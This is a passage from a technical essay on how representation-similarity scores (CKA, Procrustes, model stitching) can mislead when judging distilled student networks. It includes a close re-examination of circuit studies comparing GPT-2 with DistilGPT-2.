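A high similarity score between separately trained networks tends to accompany other properties that researchers care about, such as similar features and similar accuracy, because the same training produced all of them. Training on the score can break this correlation, because gradient descent makes whatever changes raise the score fastest, and those changes need not make the networks' features or accuracy more similar.

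### A feature with 1% of the variance

Suppose a teacher's layer has two features that vary independently, $p$ with a variance of 100 and $q$ with a variance of 1. The correct label depends only on $q$. A student with a single unit that copies $p$ then has a linear CKA with the teacher of

$$\frac{100^2}{\sqrt{100^2+1^2}\,\times 100} \approx 0.99995$$

A linear projector does almost as well, recovering $p$ exactly and missing $q$, which accounts for 1/101, or about 1%, of the teacher's variance. But the student's representation contains no information about the label, so the student can only guess. A student that copies $q$ instead could label every input correctly, yet its CKA is about 0.01 and it leaves 99% of the teacher's variance unexplained.

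Giving the first student a second unit wouldn't help much. Learning $q$ perfectly would raise its CKA by only 0.00005, which is a very weak incentive. Most recipes also include a loss on the labels or on the teacher's outputs, and that loss would make the student learn $q$. But the high CKA would still be no evidence that the student computes $q$ as the teacher does.

Batch-normalising the teacher's features would make the comparison fairer. Each student would then have a CKA of 0.71 and leave half the variance unexplained. But normalising would also give any meaningless low-variance feature in the teacher as much weight as the others.

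Trained networks do have features like $q$. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tested the effect of removing low-variance principal components from a network's features. CKA was insensitive to this change even when the removal made a classifier trained on those features much less accurate.

### Optimising data directly against a score

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, measured how high a similarity score can go before the matched data contain the information the task needs. For each electrode recording from five monkey experiments, they generated a table of random numbers of the same size and adjusted the numbers by gradient descent until the score was close to 1. As the score rose, they trained simple classifiers to read information about the task from the synthetic data. These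 data didn't come from a network, so the results show which features can score highly when nothing else constrains them. A real student is also constrained by its architecture, real inputs and usually a task loss.

In two of the experiments, monkeys watched coloured moving dots and reported either the colour or the direction, depending on a cue. Cloos and colleagues measured how high the synthetic data had to score before a classifier could read the cue from them with accuracy 90% of the way from chance to that achieved with the recording. In one experiment, the required score ranged from less than 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the similarity measure. In the other, data optimised for CKA or ordinary linear regression never encoded the cue as well as the recording did, even with scores near 1.

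The regression result matters most for feature matching, because a matching loss with a linear projector also rewards the share of variance explained. Testing the map on conditions left out of the fit and penalising large weights didn't always solve the problem.

Procrustes measures did better. They find the rotation or reflection that brings one set of features closest to the other, and score how well the two agree. Angular Procrustes expresses this agreement as an angle, rescaled so that 1 is perfect. A score of 0.5 was enough in the first dot experiment, but more than 0.8 was needed in the second, so no fixed score counts as high, even for a single measure.

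The difference between the measures comes from how they weight variance. Suppose one principal component of a dataset, with variance $\lambda_k$, gives way to random noise of the same variance. Cloos and colleagues show that CKA between the original and the altered data is about

$$1 - \frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

while normalised Bures similarity, which is the cosine of the Procrustes angle, is about

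$$1 - \frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

A component with a hundredth of the largest variance therefore has a ten-thousandth of the weight in CKA. Angular Procrustes is more sensitive still to small losses, because near a perfect match the angle changes quickly as its cosine falls. Applying these measures to $p$ and $q$ gives:

| Measure | Student with only $p$ | Student with only $q$ |
|---|---|---|
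| Linear CKA | 0.99995 | 0.01 |
| Linear regression, share of variance explained | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Normalised Bures similarity | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| Angular Procrustes | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Accuracy on the label | chance | perfect |

Angular Procrustes penalises the missing feature about a thousand times as much as CKA does. But it still scores the useless student far above the useful one, giving it 0.94, which many researchers would consider high.

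During the optimisation, the synthetic data acquired the high-variance components first. Cloos and colleagues acknowledge that the optimiser may partly explain this order. But when they replaced the recordings with random numbers that had the same variances, the components appeared at almost the same scores. So the spread of variance in the target largely determines which components a given score indicates, whatever the features represent.

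### Changing CKA without changing the answers

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, ran a similar experiment on whole networks. They took a classifier that scored 85.9% on CIFAR-10 and trained it further on two losses. The first used output distillation, with the original network as the teacher, to keep the answers the same. The second pushed the CKA scores between the network's own layers towards chosen targets.

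| Target for the CKA scores | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original network | 85.9 |
| First and last layers as similar as possible | 85.4 |
| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5 |
| All layers as dissimilar as possible | 85.4 |

The researchers also trained the network to make its grid of similarity scores look like a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a sword, and a bow and arrow, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. These scores compare layers within one network, not a student with its teacher. But the training objective has the same form as in many feature-matching methods, with one loss on the teacher's outputs and another on the similarity between hidden layers. The network satisfied both, yet an observer could learn almost nothing from the similarity scores about how it classified images.

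When Davari and colleagues examined the network with maximally similar layers, they found that it had moved part of one class far away from all the other images in its last hidden layer. Some arithmetic shows why this might work. Take two layers that hold unrelated features, each with a variance of 1, so that their CKA is 0. Now give both layers an extra unit that is 100 for the same 1% of images and 0 for the rest. The extra unit has a variance of 99, and if it is unrelated to the original features, CKA rises to

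$$\frac{99^2}{1+99^2} \approx 0.9999$$

The layers still have nothing else in common, and the next layer can ignore the extra unit by giving it no weight.

Outliers can also push the score down. If two layers are identical and only one of them gets the extra unit, CKA falls from 1 to about 0.01. Davari and colleagues prove a general version of this. Move some of the points in a set of features a distance $c$ in one direction, leaving a share $\rho$ of them (at most half) where they were. As $c$ grows, CKA between the original and the altered features approaches

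$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{v}\cdot\sqrt{D}$$

where $m$ is the mean of the points that stay, $v$ is the average squared length of all the original points, and $D$ measures how many directions they effectively spread over. The same limit applies when a minority moves, with the two groups exchanged, so one distant point among 10,000 makes the first factor about 1/10,000. In a test on a trained network, they moved points in a direction that kept the classes separate. CKA fell nearly to 0, although a single linear classifier labelled both versions with over 90% accuracy.

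In distillation the teacher's weights are fixed, so the student can't introduce the same outliers into both networks, but it could exploit outliers the teacher already has. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a few dominant images caused the high CKA between the late layers of some large networks. With such a teacher, a student could get a high score by matching the teacher's responses to those few images and little else.

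Even without such tricks, CKA can be high between networks that learned different things. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on correct labels with one trained on random labels and an untrained one. The networks' early layers had fairly high CKA, but their filters looked drastically different. High CKA in a matched student's early layers therefore means little without an independent student for comparison.

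### A CKA term in a study of brain signals

Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (2026), in *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, trained a network to identify which movement a person was imagining from electrical activity recorded on the scalp. This was not a distillation study. Because these signals vary a lot from person to person, the researchers added a loss term that rewarded CKA between different people's features. They then used a different measure on held-out data to test how closely the similarities among five imagined movements, as represented in the features, matched across 19 people.

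| Weight on the CKA term | Held-out agreement | Rise in CKA during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.153 ± 0.085 | |
| 1 | 0.170 ± 0.076 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 0.118 ± 0.035 | 0.040 |
| 30 | 0.135 ± 0.023 | 0.039 |

The ranges are standard deviations over three runs. Agreement was 0.153 without the term, 0.170 with a weight of 1, and 0.135 with the largest weight, 30. Both drops to 0.135 are within the variation between runs, so the results don't show that the term did harm, but it brought no visible benefit.

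Notaro and colleagues take the results as evidence against the idea that the term just needed more weight. That seems right, but CKA never got much above 0.54 at any weight, even on the training data. The experiment therefore shows that a CKA term can have little effect. It is weaker evidence about a student that reaches a CKA of 0.95 by training for it.

Notaro and colleagues also estimated a ceiling, the agreement one could expect given how noisy the data were. As the weight rose from 0 to 30, the ceiling fell from 0.326 to 0.252 because the features had become less reliable. This narrowed the gap between agreement and ceiling from 0.173 to 0.116, which a distillation study could mistake for progress.

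### Stitching the student into the teacher

CKA and regression compare activations but don't test what a network can do with them. Model stitching tests this by feeding the student's features through a projector, called the stitch, into the teacher's later layers and measuring how well the combined network does the task. Only the stitch is trained, and it is normally a linear map plus a constant so that it can't do much computation of its own. SimKD produces a permanently stitched network because it keeps its projector and the teacher's classifier.

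Stitching gives the right answer for $p$ and $q$. The first student fails because the teacher's later layers depend on $q$, and no stitch can produce $q$ from $p$. The second student passes, even though its CKA is 0.01.

There are two common ways to train a stitch. Direct matching minimises the distance between the stitched features and the receiving network's own, as the FitNets loss does if the student is frozen. Task-loss matching adjusts the stitch until the combined network gives the correct labels. Task-loss matching is more popular, but it can be badly misleading.

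Balogh and Jelasity used task-loss matching to stitch a ResNet-18 to itself. They fed the output of the eighth and last block back in after the first block, so the features passed through most of the network twice. The stitched network was as accurate as the intact one. *Model Stitching* had already reported unexpectedly high accuracy from small ResNets. Balogh and Jelasity also ran an easy test of whether a layer is rated as most similar to itself. With task-loss matching, this happened only 64% of the time in ResNet-18 and 24% in a small vision transformer, compared with every time for CKA and direct matching.

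To find out why, they trained a detector for each layer to recognise its normal activations. In most cases, the detectors could easily distinguish the activations produced by task-loss stitches from normal ones. The stitches had produced unusual inputs to the later layers that happened to result in the right labels. When direct matching gave a high similarity score, the activations were close to normal.

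In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) show that task-loss stitching can succeed even when the two networks rely on entirely different information. In their first experiment, one network had learned to classify digits by shape on randomly coloured backgrounds, and another had learned to classify the background colours. They trained and tested the stitch on images in which colour and digit always went together. At all five positions they tried, feeding the colour network's features into the shape network gave higher accuracy than the shape network achieved alone.

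The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape, so they trained a network on plain coloured squares with no digits and stitched it into one that had learned greyscale digits. The combined network classified the squares with 100% accuracy at every stitching position. They then replaced the first network with made-up features for ten classes, each a random vector plus noise. These also stitched successfully into a digit classifier.

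With larger networks, the position of the stitch mattered:

| Features → receiving network | Early stitch (%) | Last stitch (%) | Receiving network on its own task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on photographs → birdsong classifier | 15.4 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Clustered noise → ImageNet classifier | 4.8 | 100 | 76.1 |
| Network trained on ImageNet with altered textures → ImageNet classifier | 10.6 | 49.2 | 76.1 |

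Smith and colleagues suggest that the successful stitches worked because the features already formed a separate cluster for each class. The stitch then only has to send each cluster to a place where the receiving network gives the desired label, even if that label is wrong. When they stitched a digit classifier to itself and trained the stitch to call each 0 a 1, each 1 a 2 and so on, stitches at the later positions again worked well. Smith and Marcu had already argued in a 2024 workshop paper, *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, that identical predictions can come from very different information.

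A distilled student that classifies well will have well-separated clusters near its output, whatever it learned from the teacher. A successful task-loss stitch at a late layer therefore shows little more than that the student is accurate. A successful stitch at an early layer is harder to achieve and more interesting, but Balogh and Jelasity's self-stitching experiments show that it can also happen for reasons other than similarity.

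Direct matching can also miss differences between networks. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trained one network on photographs in which a coloured pixel revealed the class. It relied on the pixel so heavily that it did barely better than chance on ordinary photographs. They then stitched it into a normal classifier, using images that contained the pixel. At deep layers, the two networks appeared highly similar with every method of training the stitch, including direct matching.

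Their remedy is to start from random noise for each training image and adjust the pixels until the first network's features are almost the same as for the image. They then train the stitch on these artificial inputs, with the second network's responses to them as the target, and test it on ordinary images. The stitch still works if both networks are insensitive to the same differences between inputs, but it learns the wrong targets if the second network responds differently to the artificial input and the real image. With this method, the similarity between the pixel network and the normal classifier quickly fell to chance in the deeper layers. Two normal classifiers from different random starts kept much more of their similarity.

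This test would catch the student that copied $x_3$ while its teacher computed $x_1$ XOR $x_2$, because the inputs (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are identical to that student but not to the teacher. It would also catch the student that holds only $p$. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they point out that there is no true measure of functional similarity to check the method against.

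### How much an untrained score is worth

These failures arguably rule out only careless use of similarity scores. Computing the score on held-out inputs and using a measure that the student's training didn't target both help, to different degrees.

Testing on held-out inputs reveals whether a student or projector matches the teacher's features only on its training examples. It doesn't reveal the problem with $p$ and $q$, because the first student's CKA stays near 0.99995 on any new sample with the same variances. Davari and colleagues' Christmas tree and goblin also appeared when CKA was computed on test images.

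Notaro and colleagues show how wrong a held-out score can be. They generated data for 12 artificial people whose true agreement was 0.30 and trained a small network on the data. On held-out examples, the measured agreement was 0.46. It rose to 0.84 when they made the variances and correlations the same for everyone. In another dataset the true agreement was 1, and the same adjustment raised the measured agreement from 0.69 to 0.95. The adjustment made the first estimate much worse and the second better, and a researcher with real data wouldn't know which case applied.

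A different measure is a better check, as long as the trained score doesn't already determine it. Cloos and colleagues optimised pairs of measures on one recording and found that a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but not the reverse. CKA would therefore add little evidence about a student trained on a Procrustes-type loss, while a high Procrustes score would be informative about a student trained on CKA. The higher CKA that Chen, Wang and colleagues found before the projector is evidence of intermediate strength, because their cosine loss encouraged it only indirectly.

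We can roughly measure how useful a similarity score is in networks that were not trained to raise it. Balogh and Jelasity removed more and more directions from a network's features and checked whether each similarity measure fell along with the accuracy of a linear classifier. Across six combinations of network and dataset, the rank correlation was 0.63 to 0.90 for CKA and 0.86 to 0.92 for stitching with direct matching. A correlation of 1 would mean that the measure ranked the damaged features in the same order as the classifier's accuracy did. The correlations are probably lower for a matched student, because its training may have raised the score without improving the classifier. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) also reports tests in which no measure was consistently the best.

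The similarity score also depends on the choice of held-out data. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets. Pairs of models that were relatively similar on one dataset were not always relatively similar on another. Similarity was strongly related to differences in accuracy on datasets from a single domain, such as images of one kind of object, but the relation was weak on specialised images and varied widely elsewhere. A score from one test set is therefore weak evidence of how student and teacher compare on other kinds of image.

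Some theory supports the defenders. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment, the kind of similarity CKA measures, can bound the error of a stitched network. But any such bound must also hold for $p$ and $q$, where a CKA of 0.99995 goes with complete failure, so it can be tight only if the later layers don't depend heavily on low-variance features.

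Low scores can be more informative than high ones. If a student was trained to predict its teacher's features and a newly fitted linear map still explains little of their variance on new inputs, most of that variance can't be recovered linearly from the student's features. This argument works for regression and direct matching, because the best map can be computed exactly. It is weaker for CKA, which a few outliers can lower, and for task-loss stitching, where training may have failed to find a good stitching layer.

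A good score on new inputs from a measure that training didn't target can support the claim that one can decode the teacher's features from the student's. It can't support a stronger claim, however carefully the researcher chooses the measure. Students B, C and D have identical hidden layers, so they get the same score on every such measure, and each of them stitches perfectly into the teacher.

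## Circuit studies of distilled language models

Distinguishing students like B, C and D requires intervening on a running network. Two recent studies do this with DistilGPT-2, a six-layer student of the twelve-layer GPT-2 small. DistilGPT-2's release files contradict both studies' description of it as the product of output distillation. If that description were correct, the studies' findings would have no bearing on feature matching.

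### How Hugging Face trained DistilGPT-2

The company Hugging Face released both DistilBERT and DistilGPT-2. Its documentation, Hugging Face's *Distil* (2019), states that the same method produced both, while the model card, Hugging Face's *DistilGPT2*, calls the two procedures similar and doesn't list the losses. The exact settings appear in a forum thread, *Distilgpt2 pre-training configuration*, started by a user who had failed to reproduce the model. They match the weights in the documentation's first example command for DistilBERT:

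| Loss | Weight for DistilBERT | Weight for DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's softened predictions | 5 | 5 |
| Predicting masked words (BERT) or the next word (GPT-2) | 2 | 2 |
| Cosine loss on hidden states | 1 | 1 |

DistilGPT-2 is only weakly feature-matched to its teacher. The DistilBERT paper doesn't specify which layer the cosine loss compares. In the code from September 2019, two weeks before the release of DistilGPT-2, the loss compares only the last hidden state, as Hugging Face's *[distillation] big update w/ new weights* (2019) shows. GPT-2 turns that state into word scores with a single matrix, so the cosine loss adds little to what matching the teacher's predictions already requires. No loss acts directly on the student's first five layers.

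Both students also start from copied layers. The configuration for DistilGPT-2 loads a file called "gpt2_0247911", and the digits are the numbers of six teacher layers, counting from 0. The code copies the same six for DistilBERT:

| Student layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts as a copy of teacher layer | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 11 |

Copying a layer keeps its attention heads in order, so head 1 in the student's layer 4 (L4H1) starts with the same weights as the teacher's L9H1.

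### Continuing a list of numbers

In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) tested GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 on prompts such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2", which continued past a fourth number and stopped just before the fifth. The models had to predict the fifth number. They measured the logit difference, which is how much higher a model scored the correct number than the last number in the prompt. The difference averaged 6.12 for GPT-2 and 3.75 for DistilGPT-2.

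To find the circuits, they replaced each attention head and feed-forward block, one at a time, with its average activation on scrambled prompts. They kept the components whose replacement reduced the logit difference by at least 20%. Each model retained about 80% of its logit difference when only its circuit was left intact. Ablating the circuit instead lowered the teacher's logit difference to −0.28 and the student's to −0.31.

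The two circuits have a similar overall structure. One head links each number to earlier ones, a second carries the numbers to the end of the prompt, and a third, the successor head, attends to the last number and promotes the next number. Activation patching supported these roles. For example, in both models, restoring the second head's normal output in a scrambled run recovered far more of the logit difference than restoring that of any other head in its layer.

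The table also shows where each teacher head started out in the student, which Haskins and Adams don't discuss. The last two columns give the drop in logit difference when they ablated the head.

| Role | Teacher head | Student head with the same role | Where the teacher head was copied | Drop in teacher (%) | Drop in student (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds repeated items | L1H5 | None | Not copied | 27.8 | – |
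| Detects numbers | L4H4 | L2H4 | L2H4 | 33.2 | 87.7 |
| Moves numbers to the end | L7H11 | L3H11 | L3H11 | 41.6 | 72.8 |
| Promotes the next number | L9H1 | L4H1 | L4H1 | 34.9 | 77.6 |

All three surviving heads are in the positions they were copied to. The student has 72 heads, so a match at the right position would be very unlikely by chance. The head that disappeared comes from a layer that was not copied to the student.

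Haskins and Adams suggest that distillation discards less important functions to save parameters. A feed-forward block in the teacher's layer 8 pushes the answer towards repeating the last number, and the student has no counterpart to it. They see this as distillation filtering out a bad habit. But layer 8 wasn't copied into the student either, so in both cases the engineers had removed the component before training began. The results show only that training didn't recreate these components, not that it discarded them.

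The evidence that the student merged two components may also reflect how the student was initialized. The feed-forward block in the student's layer 4 resembles those in the teacher's layers 9 and 10, with similarities of 0.634 and 0.687, and all three seem to help compute the next number. But the student's block started as a copy of the one in layer 9, so if the teacher's two blocks resemble each other, the copy would have resembled both without any merging. Measuring the same similarities in the student before training would show how much training contributed.

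Training changed some of the copied heads. The student's successor heads still promote the correct next number, but more selectively than the teacher's. When Haskins and Adams converted the heads' outputs into word scores, the correct number was among the top five words for 87% of prompts in the teacher and 97% in the student. The last number in the prompt, which would be a wrong answer, was among the top five for 59% of prompts in the teacher but only 4% in the student.

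### Reliance on fewer components

The student depends more heavily on each of the three heads than the teacher does. Haskins and Adams attribute this to the student's lack of backup heads, like those in GPT-2 that compensate when researchers ablate the main ones. Percentages exaggerate the gap because the student starts from a smaller logit difference. In absolute terms, ablating the number mover lowers the logit difference by about 2.5 in the teacher and about 2.7 in the student. The gaps are larger for the number detector (2.0 in the teacher, 3.3 in the student) and the successor head (2.1 in the teacher, 2.9 in the student).

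They repeated the ablations with BERT and DistilBERT, and with Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron 4B, a student made by removing 16 of Llama's 32 layers and training the rest on the teacher's outputs. The table gives the average percentage drop in logit difference over all components on the number task:

| Teacher → student | Teacher | Student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Minitron | 0.84 | 2.20 | 2.6 |
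| GPT-2 → DistilGPT-2 | 3.06 | 12.24 | 4.0 |
| BERT → DistilBERT | 6.26 | 16.89 | 2.7 |

Each student has half as many components as its teacher. Dividing the same total effect among them would double the average effect per component, so a ratio of 2 would be unsurprising even without distillation. The ratios here are higher, particularly for DistilGPT-2, but without an independent six-layer model for comparison, it is unclear how much of the excess comes from distillation. The DistilBERT percentages are also unreliable because that model can barely do the task. Its logit difference was 0.49 on 100 prompts and −0.17 on a larger set.

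Copied weights explain less of DistilBERT's similarity to BERT. Haskins and Adams matched two attention heads and two feed-forward blocks in DistilBERT to counterparts in BERT, but only one of the four started as a copy of its counterpart. This suggests some functions moved to different components during training, although the matches could instead be loose. For instance, the student's number detector links each number only to the one before it, while the teacher's links it to all earlier numbers.

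The most informative of the four components is the feed-forward block in the last layer, the only one copied from BERT. The cosine loss compares the hidden state just after this block, and the block's activations are very similar in the two models (0.928). Yet ablating it lowers the logit difference by 77% in BERT and only 5% in DistilBERT, so the student hardly uses it for this task. This is close to the case of student B, although DistilBERT's score on the task was low to begin with.

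### A score for matching influence

Tracing circuits by hand takes a long time, so Haskins and Adams also propose an automatic measure. Each component $c$ gets an influence score $I(c)$, the drop in logit difference when it is ablated, divided by the largest drop in that model. Each teacher component is then paired with the most similar student component $\pi(c)$ of the same type. For attention heads, similarity $S$ is the cosine between their average activations. For feed-forward blocks, it compares the three directions in which the activations vary most. The alignment score is

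$$A = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{c}\, S\big(c,\pi(c)\big)\,\Big(1-\big|I_T(c)-I_S(\pi(c))\big|\Big)$$

where $|M|$ is the number of pairs. Unlike CKA, this measure includes the results of interventions, so it should come closer to measuring shared mechanism. The results suggest otherwise. The logit differences below follow from the averages and gaps that the paper reports:

| Task | Teacher → student | Teacher's logit difference | Student's logit difference | Alignment |
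|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Llama → Minitron | 3.24 | 2.53 | 0.981 |
| Numbers | Llama → Minitron | 4.18 | 4.87 | 0.978 |
| Numbers | GPT-2 → DistilGPT-2 | 6.12 | 3.92 | 0.945 |
| Number words | GPT-2 → DistilGPT-2 | 3.85 | −1.68 | 0.940 |
| Mary and John | GPT-2 → DistilGPT-2 | 3.16 | −0.54 | 0.918 |
| Numbers | BERT → DistilBERT | 0.72 | −0.17 | 0.887 |
| Mary and John | BERT → DistilBERT | 3.15 | 1.35 | 0.880 |
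| Number words | BERT → DistilBERT | −0.08 | −0.73 | 0.841 |
| Numbers | GPT-2 and DistilBERT (not a pair) | 6.12 | −0.17 | 0.765 |

DistilGPT-2 ranks the wrong answer above the right one on number words ("four, five, six") and on the Mary-and-John task, yet its alignment score with GPT-2 is above 0.9. DistilBERT ranks the right name higher on the Mary-and-John task but has a lower alignment score. Haskins and Adams conclude that performance doesn't reliably indicate internal similarity. But a student that can't do the task can hardly be carrying out the teacher's computation for it, so the alignment measure is probably flawed.

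One reason is that most components have almost no influence on any one task. GPT-2 has 156 components. Suppose ten of them perform the whole task, their counterparts in the student have no influence, and every other component matches perfectly. The ten pairs would contribute nothing, but the score would still be 146/156, or 0.94. Another reason is that averaging a head's activations over all prompts removes whatever varies between prompts, such as which name the head copies. Dividing by the largest drop also hides whether any of a model's components have a sizeable effect.

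As a check, Haskins and Adams added random noise to the student's activations, and the score fell to about 0.2. The drop shows that the measure responds to damage, but not that it can detect a working student that computes differently from its teacher. The closest available baseline for unrelated models is the last row of the table, where two models that were never teacher and student score 0.765.

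### High CKA and a failed circuit

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, compared GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 using similarity scores and circuits. They compared each student layer with the teacher layer at about the same relative depth, using 1,000 children's stories. The mean CKA was 0.921, with values falling from 0.9998 for the earliest layers to 0.967 in the middle and 0.790 at the end.

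The near-perfect early score comes from initialization rather than distillation. The student starts with the teacher's embeddings and layer 0, so its CKA with the teacher at that layer is exactly 1 before training. The cosine loss targets only the last layer, where cosine similarity was 0.969 but CKA was only 0.790. Again, the student looks closer to the teacher on the measure used in its training loss.

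Faumi and Sumanathilaka then tested the Mary-and-John task, or indirect object identification. GPT-2 ranked the correct name higher in 94.8% of 1,000 prompts, and DistilGPT-2 did so in 35.2%. Guessing between the two names would give 50%, so the student systematically ranks the wrong one higher. They suggest that it may simply favour the name that appears more often, but they don't test this.

In GPT-2, attention heads called name movers copy the correct name to the output. Faumi and Sumanathilaka looked for student heads with similar attention patterns and found correlations of up to 0.78, but none of these heads attended selectively to the correct name. They also measured how much each layer directly raises the correct name's score relative to the wrong name's. The largest contribution was 2.74 in the teacher and 0.017 in the student, which suggests that the circuit does not work in the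 student.

They explain the failure by depth. The name movers are in layers 9 to 11, and the student has only layers 0 to 5, so they treat those heads as absent. But layers 9 and 11 are in the student, as its layers 4 and 5. The table counts the heads in GPT-2's circuit in both ways:

| Role in GPT-2 | Heads | In teacher layers 0 to 5 | In layers copied to the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to the previous word | 3 | 3 | 3 |
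| Detect a repeated name | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Induction (a second way to detect repetition) | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Steer attention away from the repeated name | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Name movers | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Negative name movers (oppose the copying) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Backup name movers | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 26 | 7 | 15 |

The student started with copies of more than half of the circuit, including three of the five name movers. Faumi and Sumanathilaka didn't patch most of these copies. They patched seven student heads at the positions that the circuit's early heads occupy in the teacher, but only the two in layer 0 had started as copies of those heads. The student's L5H5, for example, started as a copy of the teacher's L11H5, not of its induction head L5H5. Patching the seven heads had little effect, but this doesn't show what happened to the copies that weren't patched.

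Haskins and Adams found traces of the circuit in the student, although the circuit as a whole no longer produces the right name. The student's L5H2 has a similar attention pattern to a GPT-2 name mover, but attends much less to the correct name. It started as a copy of the teacher's L11H2, which is also a name mover. The student head they matched to an induction head, L3H10, started as a copy of a different induction head, the teacher's L7H10, and now has a weaker pattern. A head that attends to the previous word is almost unchanged in the position it was copied to.

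Depth alone probably doesn't explain the result. The longest chain in the circuit has four steps, from the previous-word heads to the name movers, which fits in six layers. DistilBERT also has six layers and ranks the correct name higher, but the comparison is loose because BERT models process text in both directions.

The choice of layers may matter more. The student received its induction heads from the teacher's layer 7, along with the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so these steering heads couldn't use the induction heads' output. The steering heads in layer 8 could have used it, but they weren't copied. Training would therefore have had to repair the broken connection, and the matching loss at the last layer evidently didn't bring that about.

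### The greater-than circuit

In the other task, the model sees a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and has to complete the year with a two-digit number greater than 32. Faumi and Sumanathilaka measured how much probability each model gave to valid endings. GPT-2 gave them 0.855 and DistilGPT-2 0.750, or 87.7% of the teacher's figure.

That percentage overstates the student's performance. If the starting years are evenly spread, a model that picked two digits at random would give about half its probability to later years, which is already 58% of the teacher's figure. But the student can do the task, since it chose a later year in 87.3% of prompts, compared with 94.0% for the teacher.

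In GPT-2, the head L9H1 attends to the starting year and helps the model favour later years. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found a head in the student, L4H1, whose attention pattern has a mean correlation of 0.945 with that of L9H1. Layer 9 contributes most to the answer in GPT-2, and layer 4 does in the student. They describe this as active remapping, in which the student moved the teacher's mechanism into its shallower stack.

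However, the student's L4H1 started as a copy of the teacher's L9H1, and the same pair served as successor heads in the number task. The engineers moved the head from layer 9 to layer 4 when they chose which layers to copy, and distillation preserved it, or at least didn't destroy it. Faumi and Sumanathilaka mention the copied layers when they discuss why early layers match, but they don't connect them to this head.

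The correlation is also limited evidence about what the head does. On the Mary-and-John task, a student head had a correlation of 0.78 with a name mover but did not perform the same function. A stronger test would replace L4H1's activation with its value on a sentence with a different year, do the same to L9H1 in the teacher, and compare how the two models' answers change.

Two early heads in GPT-2, L0H1 and L1H5, encode the starting year. Faumi and Sumanathilaka patched each head's activations from a normal prompt into a corrupted one. This recovered 0.61 and 0.56 of the lost performance in the teacher, and 0.52 and 0.47 for the heads at the same positions in the student. The student's L0H1 started as a copy of the teacher's L0H1, but its L1H5 started as a copy of the teacher's L2H5, so its similarity to the teacher's L1H5 doesn't come from copying that head. Either training gave the student's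 L1H5 a new role, or the teacher's L2H5 already had a similar one. Haskins and Adams, who worked with numbers in a list, had found no student counterpart to the teacher's L1H5. Faumi and Sumanathilaka acknowledge that they haven't traced the paths from the two early heads to the comparison head.

### The missing comparison

Faumi and Sumanathilaka recommend distillation losses that align hidden layers at the points that matter for a circuit. DistilGPT-2 was already trained with a loss that aligned its last hidden state with its teacher's, but the Mary-and-John circuit still failed. This counts against the idea that any kind of feature matching is enough to preserve a mechanism. It is much weaker evidence about methods like TinyBERT's, which match hidden states and attention at several depths.

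The results on the greater-than task and the number task can't be credited to feature matching either, because copied weights are a simpler explanation. Minitron also starts from its teacher's layers, and it has the highest alignment scores even though its reported training uses only the teacher's outputs. It is about fifty times as large as DistilGPT-2 and was trained on different data, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the cosine loss. But Minitron does show that high alignment scores don't require that loss.

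A proper control would be a second DistilGPT-2 with the same starting weights, data and output losses but no cosine loss. No published circuit study appears to include one. It would be easy to train, because a single option in the training script sets the weight of the cosine loss (Hugging Face, 2019). Sanh and colleagues trained one DistilBERT without the cosine loss and another from random weights, but reported only their scores on language tasks. Wang, Weissweiler and colleagues (2023) compared several feature losses and choices of copied layers for BERT students. The choice of layers significantly affected performance when the student learned a single task, but they didn't examine circuits.

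Training four students would separate the effects of copied layers and the feature loss: one with both, one with neither, and one with each alone. If the greater-than head appeared at L4H1 only in the two students with copied layers, the copying would explain its position. If students with random starting weights developed matching heads only when trained with the feature loss, that would be good evidence that feature matching can transfer a mechanism. Testing the copied layers before any training would add a fifth comparison with little extra work.

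## Training the student to match causal roles

None of the losses described so far measures how the output responds when a hidden activation changes. Researchers can add this to training by making the same change in both networks and penalising the student if its output doesn't respond as the teacher's does.

### Swapping activations between two inputs

The swap in the toy example, which replaced the subtotal with its value on another input, was an interchange intervention. After the swap, the teacher's output became 6, while students B, C and D gave 9, 7.5 and 6. A loss equal to the squared difference from the teacher's altered output would be 9 for B, 2.25 for C and 0 for D, so training on this loss would favour D.

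*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced this kind of training to make a network follow a hand-written algorithm. Its smallest example is a network that computes AND, which is true only if both input bits are 1. One hidden unit is $0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2$, the other is $0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$, and the network outputs "true" if they add up to more than 1. Its output is correct for all four inputs. But if the first unit takes its value from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), the sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and the network outputs "false". The algorithm has one variable for each input bit, so the same swap sets both variables to 1 and it outputs "true".

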